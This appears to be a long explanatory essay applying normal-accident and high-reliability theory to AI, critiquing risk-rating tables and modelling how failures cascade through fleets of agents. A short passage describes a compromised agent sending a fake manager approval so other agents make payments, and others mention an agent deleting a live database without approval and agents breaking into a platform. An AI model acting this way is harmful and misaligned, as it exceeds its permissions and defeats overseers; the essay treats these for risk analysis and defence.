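At Three Mile Island, four failures occurred within the first 13 seconds, according to *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for an Ohio University course. Two cooling pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves that workers had closed during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that might have revealed this. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open. Its indicator light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators thought it was shut while coolant drained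 for 140 minutes.

Three of the four failures had happened before, and Perrow writes that operators could easily have handled any of them separately. When the failures happened together, the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. More than half of the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

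Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable property of the system, even if they are rare. Suppose each plant of some type has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a system accident each year. A single plant that runs for 40 years has a 3.9% chance of having at least one, while a country with 400 such plants should expect about 16 in that time. The owner of one plant and the regulator of all 400 could reasonably disagree about whether the technology is safe.

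### The nine-cell table

Williams and Yampolskiy turn the grid into a table for rating AI systems, adapted from Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia. For each target, the analyst judges the coupling and interactions around the AI component, then looks up the risk of a system accident in the table.

| Coupling | Linear | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
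| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A Roomba's movement around a home has medium coupling and moderate complexity, so its rating is Medium. HAL-9000's control of life support also has moderate complexity, but its coupling is high, so its rating is High.

Scoring each property from 0 to 2 and adding the scores gives the same nine ratings. A total of 0 or 1 is Low, 2 is Medium, 3 is High and 4 is Catastrophic. A dam therefore gets a Medium for its coupling, and a university gets one for its complexity. Perrow, however, thought system accidents needed both properties. He attributed accidents at dams to the failure of a single component, a preventable and much more common cause. Multiplying the scores would come closer to his theory, since the dam and the university would both get 0.

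It is also unclear what the ratings measure. Williams and Yampolskiy call them the risk of a system accident in one place and the severity of the accident in another. But nothing in the table depends on the stakes. A training simulator that copied every connection in a chemical plant would get the same Catastrophic rating as the plant, though it could not hurt anyone. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, similarly object that Perrow's own grid covers only likelihood, and that a sweets factory can have complex interactions with no risk of a large explosion.

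The grid bears on one part of severity, the chance that a component failure will grow into something larger. Williams and Yampolskiy use other ratings, such as maximum damage, for the size of the resulting harm.

The scales cause a smaller problem. Williams and Yampolskiy use three levels of coupling because they think finer distinctions would be arbitrary, but they ask for a score from 1 to 5 and do not explain how to convert that score to a level. An analyst who gives a system a 4 has to guess whether that counts as medium or high.

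### Slack and connections

Perrow also defines tight coupling differently from Williams and Yampolskiy. For Perrow, it is mainly a lack of slack and time. *Book Review* explains that a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly compared with human thinking. Williams and Yampolskiy stress the number and strength of the AI's connections to other components, so a tightly coupled system has dense connections and many paths between its parts.

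These definitions can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose one AI sends a sales forecast to 30 departments, each of which discusses it at a monthly meeting, so people have weeks to notice a mistake. Another AI controls a single valve that responds immediately. The valve system is more tightly coupled under Perrow's definition, but the forecasting system is more tightly coupled if we count connections.

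The framework already covers the slack between an AI and its target under time delay, so rating it again as coupling counts the same danger twice. Williams and Yampolskiy sometimes do this, as when they call a Roomba loosely coupled to the cleanliness of the floor because the floor gets dirty slowly. Perrow's idea of slack also includes substitutes and alternative methods, which overlap with correctability.

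The number of connections indicates how many other components a failure could reach, which time delay cannot show. But counting connections also makes the coupling score overlap with complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy list feedback loops as a feature of tight coupling, whereas Perrow lists them under complexity. An analyst who finds several feedback loops might raise both scores by one level, which could move a system from Low to High because of a single feature. An analyst could keep these factors separate by recording which components the AI affects and how much time is available at each link.

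### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others objected that some organisations run hazardous systems for decades with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and other cases to find habits that might explain the good records. According to a summary by Leveson and colleagues, staff in these organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to daily operations. Several people may share responsibility for one critical task. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

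We can't easily tell whether these habits produced the safety, because the researchers picked organisations with good records, and careless organisations might have some of the same habits. Leveson and colleagues add that the chosen organisations had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, staff understood nearly all of it, and safety was one of their main purposes. The researchers also observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. A company that replaces its AI model every few months has much less stable technology and understands it much less well.

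Some of the organisations may not have been counterexamples. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep wide gaps between aircraft, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues therefore consider the system loosely coupled by design. The sailor's authority to call off a landing works for a similar reason, since doing so over an empty sea is almost always safe. But at busy airports, some pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. They could not see enough of the system to know that the usually safe choice was dangerous.

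The two camps also disagree about redundancy. High-reliability researchers recommend backups and double checks, while Perrow thought these could add complexity and encourage people to take risks. The Challenger space shuttle had two rubber seals on a joint in case one failed. According to Leveson and colleagues, the first seal's failure led the second to fail, and confidence in the spare had contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. They conclude that redundancy is useful against random component failures in loosely coupled systems but does not protect against design mistakes.

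### Drift from procedure

Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how a system changes over time. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, the argument starts from the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of safety is a slice with holes that move around, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Suppose a plant has four independent safety layers, each of which misses one hazard in 20. One hazard in 160,000 gets past all four. If the plant faces ten hazards a year, it will average 16,000 years between accidents, far longer than it will operate. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore write that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". But if staff gradually take shortcuts until each layer misses one hazard in five, one in 625 gets through, and the average time between accidents falls to about 62 years.

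The organisation researcher Scott Snook called this process practical drift, a "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". He developed the idea while studying an accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials. Perrow recounts that the weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters flew past them once before firing. Many small mistakes and mismatches between organisations combined to cause the accident. Nothing in more than 1,000 earlier flights had indicated how severe the outcome could be.

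In the reconciliation, high reliability theory describes the early period, when procedures are new and trained staff can manage the system. A good safety record then makes people complacent. Each group adapts the rules to its own work, and the groups coordinate less. This does little harm until an emergency or a special mission suddenly requires them to act together. They no longer know how, the system seems far more complex than it did on paper, and the kind of accident Perrow described becomes possible.

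The same thing could happen around an AI component. A hospital might require pharmacists to phone the ward whenever an AI changes a dose. If months of calls turn up no errors, busy staff may stop calling. Nobody notices the missing check until patients have to change wards in a hurry and the AI's records no longer match the beds.

Perrow rejected the reconciliation. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply by its proponents, he insisted that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been operating, and that high reliability theory cannot explain system accidents. This is his opponents' summary, but it fits his claim that such accidents can occur when nobody has done anything seriously wrong. That claim allows for drift causing some accidents, but implies that others can happen without it. Perrow does accept that designers can move a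 system on the grid, and gives air traffic control as an example, whereas drift would move a system without anyone deciding to.

### Who should be in control?

Perrow thought that tight coupling and complexity place opposite demands on an organisation. Tightly coupled processes move fast and in a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the whole system, so decisions have to come from the centre. Complex systems need local decisions, because only operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction between small failures. A nuclear plant needs both central and local decisions, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide them at once. He found that risky systems usually had too much central control, and saw no clear solution except an extensive and inefficient redesign.

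In Williams and Yampolskiy's slightly different version of the dilemma, centralisation itself reduces complexity and increases coupling, while decentralisation does the reverse. Yet for any system rated Medium or higher, they recommend reducing the complexity around the AI component and adding centralised control, to move the system towards the loosely coupled, linear corner of their table.

By Williams and Yampolskiy's own account, central control should simplify a system's interactions but tighten its coupling. An AI with medium coupling and complex interactions is rated High, and it stays High if central control simplifies the interactions by one level and tightens the coupling by one level. The same trade leaves the rating unchanged everywhere in the table, so central control lowers the rating only when it simplifies the interactions by more levels than it tightens the coupling. Williams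 and Yampolskiy warn elsewhere that well-meant safety measures can make a system brittle by centralising it, but their rule includes no check for this.

The advice makes more sense if "centralised control" means oversight. For the Roomba, they suggest an app that shows the owner the robot's map and lets the owner control it. The robot can keep cleaning if the app crashes. But if a central server had to approve every turn, one fault there could stop every robot that depended on it.

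Researchers who study high-reliability organisations would centralise goals and training but leave urgent decisions to the people nearest the problem. Designers can also loosen the coupling without changing who makes decisions. A storage tank between two stages of a chemical plant lets one stage stop for an hour while the other keeps running. Leveson and colleagues think that removing hazards, simplifying designs and separating components generally work better than adding redundancy, and usually cost less. But slack can reduce efficiency. Perrow notes that Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

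### Applying the theory to AI

Maas (2018) argues in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many uses of AI may be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear power or aviation. AI models are often opaque, so operators may not recognise a near miss and learn from it. In financial markets and on battlefields, AI systems can act too quickly for anyone to stop them. Monitors and automatic fail-safes add parts that can fail unnoticed, and competition encourages developers to release systems before testing them properly.

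Maas makes exceptions for some uses. If an algorithm recommends prison sentences, the courts act slowly enough for someone to find an error or test for bias. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and may be willing to share lessons. War lacks both this slow pace and this shared interest in safety.

Maas warns regulators not to rely solely on a human in the loop, who may serve mainly as someone to blame. Maas recommends reducing coupling or opacity where possible, and limiting an AI's speed or autonomy when it operates outside its intended setting. Maas also favours sharing incident reports and using a variety of AI designs, but calls these proposals largely speculative.

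Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, reached a different conclusion about coupling. They placed the AI of the time among complex but loosely coupled systems, because few products fed one model's output into another, and expected future AI to join nuclear plants in the tightly coupled corner. They also added two properties to Perrow's:

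- **Availability.** Anyone can download a model and run it on ordinary hardware, whereas few people can build a reactor, so failures can start in many more places.
- **Incompleteness.** AI systems work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on data unlike what they learned from.

Both additions mainly concern how often failures happen. A thousand copies of a model produce more failures than one copy, but the individual failures are not necessarily worse unless the copies fail together.

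The disagreement over coupling probably comes from different examples. Maas had trading and weapons in mind, while Bianchi and colleagues were writing mostly about language software. Coupling depends on what a firm connects the AI to. Two and a half years after the viewpoint appeared, Replit's agent could delete a live database without anyone's approval. Bianchi and colleagues had suggested a confirmation screen for a car that takes spoken commands. This would add slack as long as drivers read the screen before confirming.

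Both papers also treat an opaque model as a complex one, which is debatable. Bianchi and colleagues point out that translation programs used to work in several steps, with checks along the way, and now use a single neural network. Perrow's work supports their view, since he counts limited understanding as a sign of complexity. But a single network also has fewer separate components that can interact, and the most important change may be the loss of checks between steps.

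### How well can anyone test the theory?

A prediction that accidents are inevitable but rare is hard to refute. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash supports Perrow or the long decline in crashes supports his critics. The near misses that the political scientist Scott Sagan documented in the handling of American nuclear weapons could be evidence of luck or of strong defences. According to Perrow, Sagan compared both theories with those cases and found high reliability theory inadequate.

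A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Leveson and colleagues observe that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. But even if the chance of an accidental detonation were 1% a year, there would be about a 55% chance of going 60 years without one.

They also argue that accident rates contradict the grid, since aircraft have few accidents while mines and chemical plants have many. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Perrow was trying to explain system accidents, not all accidents, and he expected mines to suffer from ordinary component failures. He also put chemical plants in the same corner of the grid as nuclear plants, so their poor record hardly counts against him.

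Restricting the theory to system accidents protects it from such evidence but also makes it less important. Perrow writes that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. Some of the worst industrial disasters of the period therefore fall outside his theory. Bianchi and colleagues, however, write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. If experts cannot agree on whether such a famous accident fits the theory, analysts will struggle to classify an obscure failure in a company's software.

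Perrow's definition may also leave out accidents in which nothing failed. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, they produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Leveson and colleagues point out that the legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. An AI component could pass every test its developer set and still cause an accident in the same way.

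The categories are also subjective. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a process can seem complex to a novice and linear to an experienced operator. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' places on the grid from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If he did, the grid's explanation of accidents is partly circular. He thought a proper test would need systems he had not already studied and more rigorous concepts.

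Leveson and colleagues suggest rating the coupling and complexity of each system's design instead of giving a whole industry one rating. For AI, several analysts could independently rate a set of deployed systems before anyone knew which would fail. Comparing their ratings would show how subjective the categories are, and later incidents would show whether failures spread further in the systems rated highest.

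## How failures spread among agents that interact or share a model

Perrow's grid describes connections among the parts of one system. A firm may also run many AI agents that use one another's work, and a failure can become widespread among them in two ways. One agent can pass an error to others, or many agents can make the same error at once because they share a model.

Suppose a company runs 100 agents to process invoices. If one of them misreads a price and sends it to the agents that order stock, the error spreads between agents. If an update to their shared model makes all 100 misread prices that contain a comma, they fail together without exchanging a message. Cutting the links between agents would limit the damage from the single misread price but not from the faulty update.

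### How far an error travels

Let k be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One failure causes k others on average, those cause k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 20 when k is 0.95, so small changes in k have a large effect on the total as k approaches 1.

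k is roughly the number of agents that receive an output multiplied by the chance that each one accepts an error in it and makes a mistake as a result. If three agents receive each output and the chance is 30%, k is 0.9. A check that catches half of the errors would halve k to 0.45 and cut the expected total from 10 failures to 1.8. Adding a fourth recipient instead would raise k to 1.2. When k is above 1, the expected total has no limit. A cascade may still die out early by luck, but otherwise it grows until no agents are left for it to reach.

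The average can be misleading because cascades vary widely in size. If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, then at k = 0.9 about 41% of failures cause no others, and more than half of all cascades stop at one or two failures. The average is still 10 because a few cascades are very large. A firm that has seen only two or three cascades could easily conclude that they always stay small.

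Nagaraj and Lee derive the same formula for the rate of harmful events when each event makes others more likely. If a firm's agents start two failures a week on their own and k is 0.9, the firm will average 20 failures a week. Someone who only counts failures might blame unreliable agents, even though about 18 of those 20 spread through the links between agents.

### Percolation and isolated groups

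Percolation theory, developed to study how fluids seep through porous material, accounts for the size and shape of the network, which the branching calculation leaves out. Nagaraj and Lee apply it to a fleet of agents in which each agent has random links to c others on average and a failure crosses each link with probability q, so k = c × q. If we delete every link that would not carry the failure, the failure reaches exactly those agents that still have a path to its starting point.

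When k is below 1, the remaining links form only small clusters. When k is above 1, one giant cluster appears. It contains a share S of all the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−k × S).

The right-hand side is the chance that an agent has at least one remaining link into the giant cluster. S is about 31% when k is 1.2, 64% when k is 1.6 and 80% when k is 2. When k is 2, a failure that starts at a random agent therefore has about an 80% chance of reaching about 80% of the fleet. Otherwise, it stays small.

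Dividing the fleet into isolated groups limits the spread because a failure cannot leave the group where it started. How much this helps depends on whether agents keep as many contacts as before. Nagaraj and Lee first assume that they do, with all contacts inside their own group, so the failure spreads through that group as easily as it would have without the division. In a later version of their model, they delete the links between groups, so each agent has fewer contacts and k falls too. The table applies both assumptions to a fleet that starts with k = 2.

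| Isolated groups | Share of the fleet in a large outbreak, if agents keep as many contacts | k, if the firm only deletes links between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.25 |
| 16 | 5% | 0.125 |

With four groups, deleting links reduces the expected number of affected agents to two, while regrouping the same number of links still allows an outbreak to reach a fifth of the fleet. But agents may have needed the deleted links for useful work. If they write to a shared database instead, the groups are no longer isolated.

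The limits in the middle column apply to a failure that starts in one place. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who starts an outbreak in every group can still reach 80% of the fleet. A fault in a shared model would also start in every group at once.

Failures can spread between agents through both technical links and persuasion. An attacker who controls one agent might use its passwords to break into another, or might have it send a message claiming that a manager has approved a payment. The recipient then makes the payment with its own legitimate permissions. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion. Neither route could sustain a large outbreak alone, but together they give k = 1.2, and the outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. This assumes that an agent persuaded to take a harmful action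 then spreads the failure by both routes. If it can only pass on the message, the outbreak stays small.

Firms often separate networks and passwords, but those measures do not stop persuasive messages. Nagaraj and Lee suggest labeling each piece of text with its source, so that an agent can distinguish its user's instructions from another agent's request. They also recommend that such a request never carry the user's permissions, and that firms restrict which agents can message which others.

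### Experiments with teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how the arrangement of agents affects their errors. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Instructions, tools and computing budgets stayed the same while the arrangement changed. In addition to a single agent, they tried four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations:

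- **Independent.** Agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Decentralised.** Agents debate with one another over several rounds.
- **Centralised.** A coordinating agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- **Hybrid.** A coordinating agent does the same, but the other agents can also exchange messages directly.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent | Extra turns |
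|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | – |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 263% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 515% |

Kim and colleagues define amplification as the extra work that results from coordination failures, which they estimate from records of the agents' steps. The factor of 17.2 for independent teams cannot mean that they failed 17 times as often as the single agent, because the single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks and no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often. The figure is puzzling even under their definition, since they also report that independent agents had no coordination failures. They put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, although their average completion rates imply the slightly lower values in the table. Once they accounted for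 efficiency and other measures, amplification had no statistically significant relationship with performance.

Teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where agents could verify numbers. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. But extra connections did not always help. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams, and rounding errors accumulated as they passed between agents.

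The results also depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams completed 63.1% of the financial tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because several agents could research different parts at once. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, the teams completed 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. Splitting that work meant that messages used up much of the budget.

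These experiments measure how often teams fail, which is only part of severity. A benchmark counts a slightly wrong answer and a disastrous one as the same failure, and neither harms anybody. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current ones. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to help less once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks, so newer models may gain less from working in teams.

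*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a team of agents that each handle one part of a task and make errors independently. If one uncorrected error spoils the result, the risk of failure grows with the number of agents, just as it grows with the number of unreviewed steps one agent takes. A team of four agents, each with a 5% chance of error, fails 18.5% of the time. If a coordinator catches 75% of the errors, each agent's chance of an uncorrected error falls to 1.25% and the team's failure rate to 4.9%. But a single agent that did all four parts, with the same 5% error rate on each, would also fail 18.5% of the time. The calculation therefore shows the value of checking but gives little reason to prefer one agent or several.

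### Why errors survive a handoff

An agent that hands over its work has to compress what it knows into a message, and Kim and colleagues argue that this inevitably loses some information. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. The rate was 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised teams, where a coordinator combines the results.

An agent might read a draft contract and report that "the notice period is 30 days" without mentioning that it was a draft. A second agent might then write a termination letter based on that figure. To discover the mistake, the second agent would have to find and read the final contract, which the handoff was supposed to make unnecessary. A structured handoff, with fields for the source, its version and anything still unverified, would make the omission easier to notice, but the first agent could still fill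 in the fields incorrectly.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents based on language models sometimes fabricate answers and frequently misstate their confidence. An agent that trusts other agents' confident claims and questions their hesitant ones would therefore accept many errors.

Some kinds of work are also harder to verify. Reid and colleagues explain that agents do well at software engineering partly because programs can test the output and catch errors quickly. A qualified person has to check legal work. A long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with, so an early error can compound through every later step.

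Whether a firm can add the missing checks depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations follow agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A firm that governs all the agents can require structured handoffs or remove risky links between agents. It has to negotiate such changes when several organisations are involved. It can do little more on the open internet than check what its own agents receive and restrict what they may do.

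### When agents share a model

A shared fault can make failures more severe without making them more frequent. For example, 100 agents might each fail on 1% of days, with staff who can repair five a day. If the agents fail independently, more than five will fail on the same day only about once in five years. If they all fail on the same days, the average is still one failure a day, but the staff need 20 days to repair them all each time.

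Nagaraj and Lee simulate this effect with agents that handle customer sessions. On average, 3% of sessions come under attack, which makes harmful actions more frequent, wider in reach and harder to reverse. When agents share a model, a common factor makes the attacks tend to succeed across the fleet at the same time. The researchers then calculate the buffer per agent that would cover recoverable financial losses 99% of the time:

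| Fleet | Buffer per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents that share a model | $782 |

A firm running a single agent needs a large buffer because one bad session could cost far more than the average loss of $59. With 256 independent agents, some have bad sessions while others have ordinary ones, so the firm can hold about $39,000 for the whole fleet. If the agents share a model, it needs about $200,000.

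In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, pooling 256 agents that share a model reduced the buffer per agent by 65%, compared with 93% for independent agents. That reduction is larger than their text suggests, which says a fleet on one model earns "essentially no diversification credit". If all the agents always had identical losses, the buffer would stay at $2,245 each. The parameters are illustrative, including the correlation of 0.55 that represents the shared model, so the simulation illustrates how sharing a model can raise the cost of a failure but does not estimate the cost for any real firm.

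Adding more agents cannot remove the shared part of the risk. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a common fault occurs 3% of the time and causes each agent to lose 1 unit, while other losses average 0.15 units per agent. In a very large fleet, the other losses stay close to that average. The common fault is present for three-fifths of the worst 5% of the time, so the average loss in that 5% is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 units per agent, about four times the overall average of 0.18.

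Testing agents one at a time would not reveal the problem. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.80 in their tests of a single agent, all of the agent's risk measures stayed within their limits, because correlation affects how many agents fail together, not how badly one of them fails. A firm that approves each agent separately could therefore end up with a dangerous fleet even though every agent passed.

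### Checking and diversity

Agents that interact may also catch each other's errors. The teams that made 22.7% fewer factual errors mostly consisted of agents from the same family of models, so checking can help even without much diversity. One likely reason is that a model does not make the same mistake every time. A checker using the same model would be much less likely to catch a systematic fault, such as the misread commas in the invoice example, because it would misread them too.

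Using different models should reduce shared faults, but it can also lower performance and add work. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attribute largely to their stronger members. A firm might avoid some of the drop in performance by mixing equally capable models, but it would still have to test and maintain each one. That work may cost more than an occasional shared failure in a fleet that drafts marketing copy, but a fleet that makes payments could lose much more money from such a failure.

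Updating only some of the agents at a time is a cheaper, partial measure. If half of them receive a faulty update, the fault does about half as much harm, provided the staff notice it before updating the rest.

Model diversity may also fail to stop losses from rising together if agents imitate one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that run on different models but respond to what the others do. Suppose each agent would lose 0.15 units by itself, and its loss also rises by a fraction λ of the others' average. The average loss is then 0.15/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.1 in calm conditions to 0.6 under stress, the average loss rises from 0.17 to 0.375 units.

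How much agents imitate one another depends partly on the instructions their operators write. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a study of financial professionals, using language models as the subjects. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans, so they imitated others less. But when the researchers told them to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd in some cases where doing so was profitable. Nobody has yet tested whether agents imitate one another more under stress.

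### Evidence from deployed systems

Very little of this evidence comes from agents in everyday use. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a firm may have only ever had one fleet-wide failure or none, far too few to estimate how often such failures occur. A firm also cannot identify the cause from the total number of failures, because a shared fault, a cascade and imitation can all produce a sudden rise. The researchers suggest varying which agents can contact one another and seeing what changes.

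Using public records of agents that firms had deployed, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) report in *The CASE Framework* that 82% of documented failures involved more than one of four levels: individual agents, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and the automated operation of large fleets. This figure does not measure how often failures spread from agent to agent, because one agent's mistake that its human supervisor approves could also involve two levels. It may also overstate the share among all failures, because a fault that stays within one agent is less likely to reach the public record. A single case, such as the break-in by AI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, cannot provide an average value of k either.

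Firms could measure k in their own systems without waiting for an accident. Telukunta and colleagues note that engineers who run large computer systems already deliberately introduce faults to check that their safeguards work. In a test copy of its system, a firm could plant 50 harmless errors in its agents' outputs and count how many times other agents directly repeat them. If it found 20 repetitions, k would be about 0.4, and the expected total would be about 1.7 failures for each original error. The firm could also give every agent the same difficult inputs, with no contact between agents, to measure how often they make the same mistake.

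## How much damage a system could do and how well it is understood

A failure that spreads through 100 agents may do little harm if they only sort e-mail, while a single agent that controls a firm's payments could bankrupt the firm. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore estimate how much harm an AI could do through each of its targets. They imagine what a malicious person would do with the AI's controls, and consider the system's energy level and how well people understand the technology.

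### Imagining an attacker at the controls

The analyst estimates maximum damage by adding up the money, lives and anything else an attacker could destroy through each target. Williams and Yampolskiy use a human attacker as a stand-in because the true worst case would be extremely unlikely or would need a superhuman AI.

They treat the result as an upper limit, since most failures are not malicious. They found some malicious intent in only eight of 92 cases in a public database of AI incidents. An accident usually does much less harm than an attacker would, because it is not aimed at the most valuable target within reach.

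The estimate also determines which systems need safeguards. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend human oversight and conventional, non-AI safeguards whenever an AI controls something that could do a lot of damage, however simple the AI is. Welding robots, for example, have several layers of protection because they can injure people. Most research AI needs much less protection because it controls nothing important.

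The answer can depend heavily on which backups the analyst expects to work. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant:

- If the backup cooling works, the plant loses a day of production.
- If the backup fails but the containment holds, the plant may lose its core, but nobody outside is hurt.
- If the containment fails too, a meltdown could harm millions of people.

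Their procedure is to assess the component "in isolation", which favours the first answer, because someone who controls only the main cooling cannot switch off the backup. But then the figure is not an upper limit, since a second failure could cause far more harm.

An analyst could instead record all three outcomes and the probability of each. Suppose they would cost $1 million, $5 billion and $200 billion. If the backup fails one time in 1,000, and the containment fails in one of every 100 of those cases, the average loss per cooling failure is about $8 million. But if a flood can disable both cooling systems, the backup might fail one time in ten, which raises the average loss to about $700 million. A single figure for maximum damage is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also states which backups they assumed would work.

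Even a household robot can do more damage than its estimated maximum. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a Roomba's movement could cause at most $200 of damage, enough to cover some toppled furniture or a robot driven down the stairs. A similar robot did more harm than they had thought possible when it became tangled in a sleeping person's hair. It was doing its ordinary job, with no attacker involved, but they had not considered that someone might be asleep on the floor. They mention elsewhere that a Roomba could kill a very small pet, but the $200 doesn't seem to include this either.

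The maximum is therefore only the worst outcome the analyst has thought of. It also covers only one robot, and a faulty update that did $200 of damage in each of a million homes would cost $200 million. A human attacker is also a poor stand-in for an AI that works much faster than a person or runs as many copies at once.

### Energy level and knowledge gap

Williams and Yampolskiy rate the energy a system uses or produces as low for battery-operated devices, household appliances and computers, medium for transport, small factories and mining, and high for space travel, nuclear power and some chemical plants.

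The knowledge gap is the difference between how much a technology is used and how well people understand it. The gap is large when firms already use an experimental technology in their products. A mature technology has little or no gap as long as trained people operate it. The gap widens when use grows faster than understanding.

Williams and Yampolskiy combine the two factors in a table adapted from Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia. Each cell gives the amount of damage and the most distant class of victim, which ranges from the system's operators to future generations.

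| Energy level | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High, bystanders | High, bystanders | Catastrophic, future generations |
| Medium | Medium, bystanders | Medium, bystanders | High, future generations |
| Low | Low, users | Low, users | Medium, future generations |

If significant damage could reach bystanders or future generations, Williams and Yampolskiy consider an ethics committee "absolutely necessary" for the system to keep operating.

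The columns for low and medium knowledge gaps are identical, so an analyst doesn't need to decide between them. A high knowledge gap raises the damage by one level and extends the harm to future generations at every energy level.

A more serious problem is that a low-energy system can never rate above Medium. Energy is a poor guide to the danger of software, though it is a reasonable one for a chemical plant, where the energy released in an explosion does much of the harm. Knight Capital's order router ran conventional code on ordinary servers, so the table would probably rate its damage Low, yet it cost the firm more than $460 million. An AI agent on an office computer can rate no higher than Medium, even if it has access to a bank's payment system.

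Rating each target separately solves part of this problem. If a laptop controls a dam, the analyst can rate the dam's energy instead of the laptop's. But this doesn't help when the target is a database, a bank account or a reader. Williams and Yampolskiy's assessment of Microsoft's chatbot Tay is inconsistent for this reason. They write that its damage potential was high, but their table rates it Low because Tay used little energy and had a medium knowledge gap.

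Their ratings for HAL-9000, the fictional spaceship computer, have similar problems:

| Target | Maximum damage | Energy level | Knowledge gap | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life support | $10 billion and four lives | Low | Low | Low, users |
| Navigation | $10 billion and four lives | Medium | Low | Medium, bystanders |
| Social interactions with the crew | $5 billion | Low | High | Medium, future generations |

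Life support gets the lowest rating even though its failure could kill everyone aboard. Navigation has the same maximum damage but a higher rating, which implies a danger to bystanders even though there are few in deep space. Williams and Yampolskiy list maximum damage beside the rating, so a careful reader would notice the conflict, but they give no rule for resolving it.

### Measuring what an agent can reach

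For software, an alternative is to measure the AI's blast radius, which Nagaraj and Lee define as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts only what one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs fresh authorisation.

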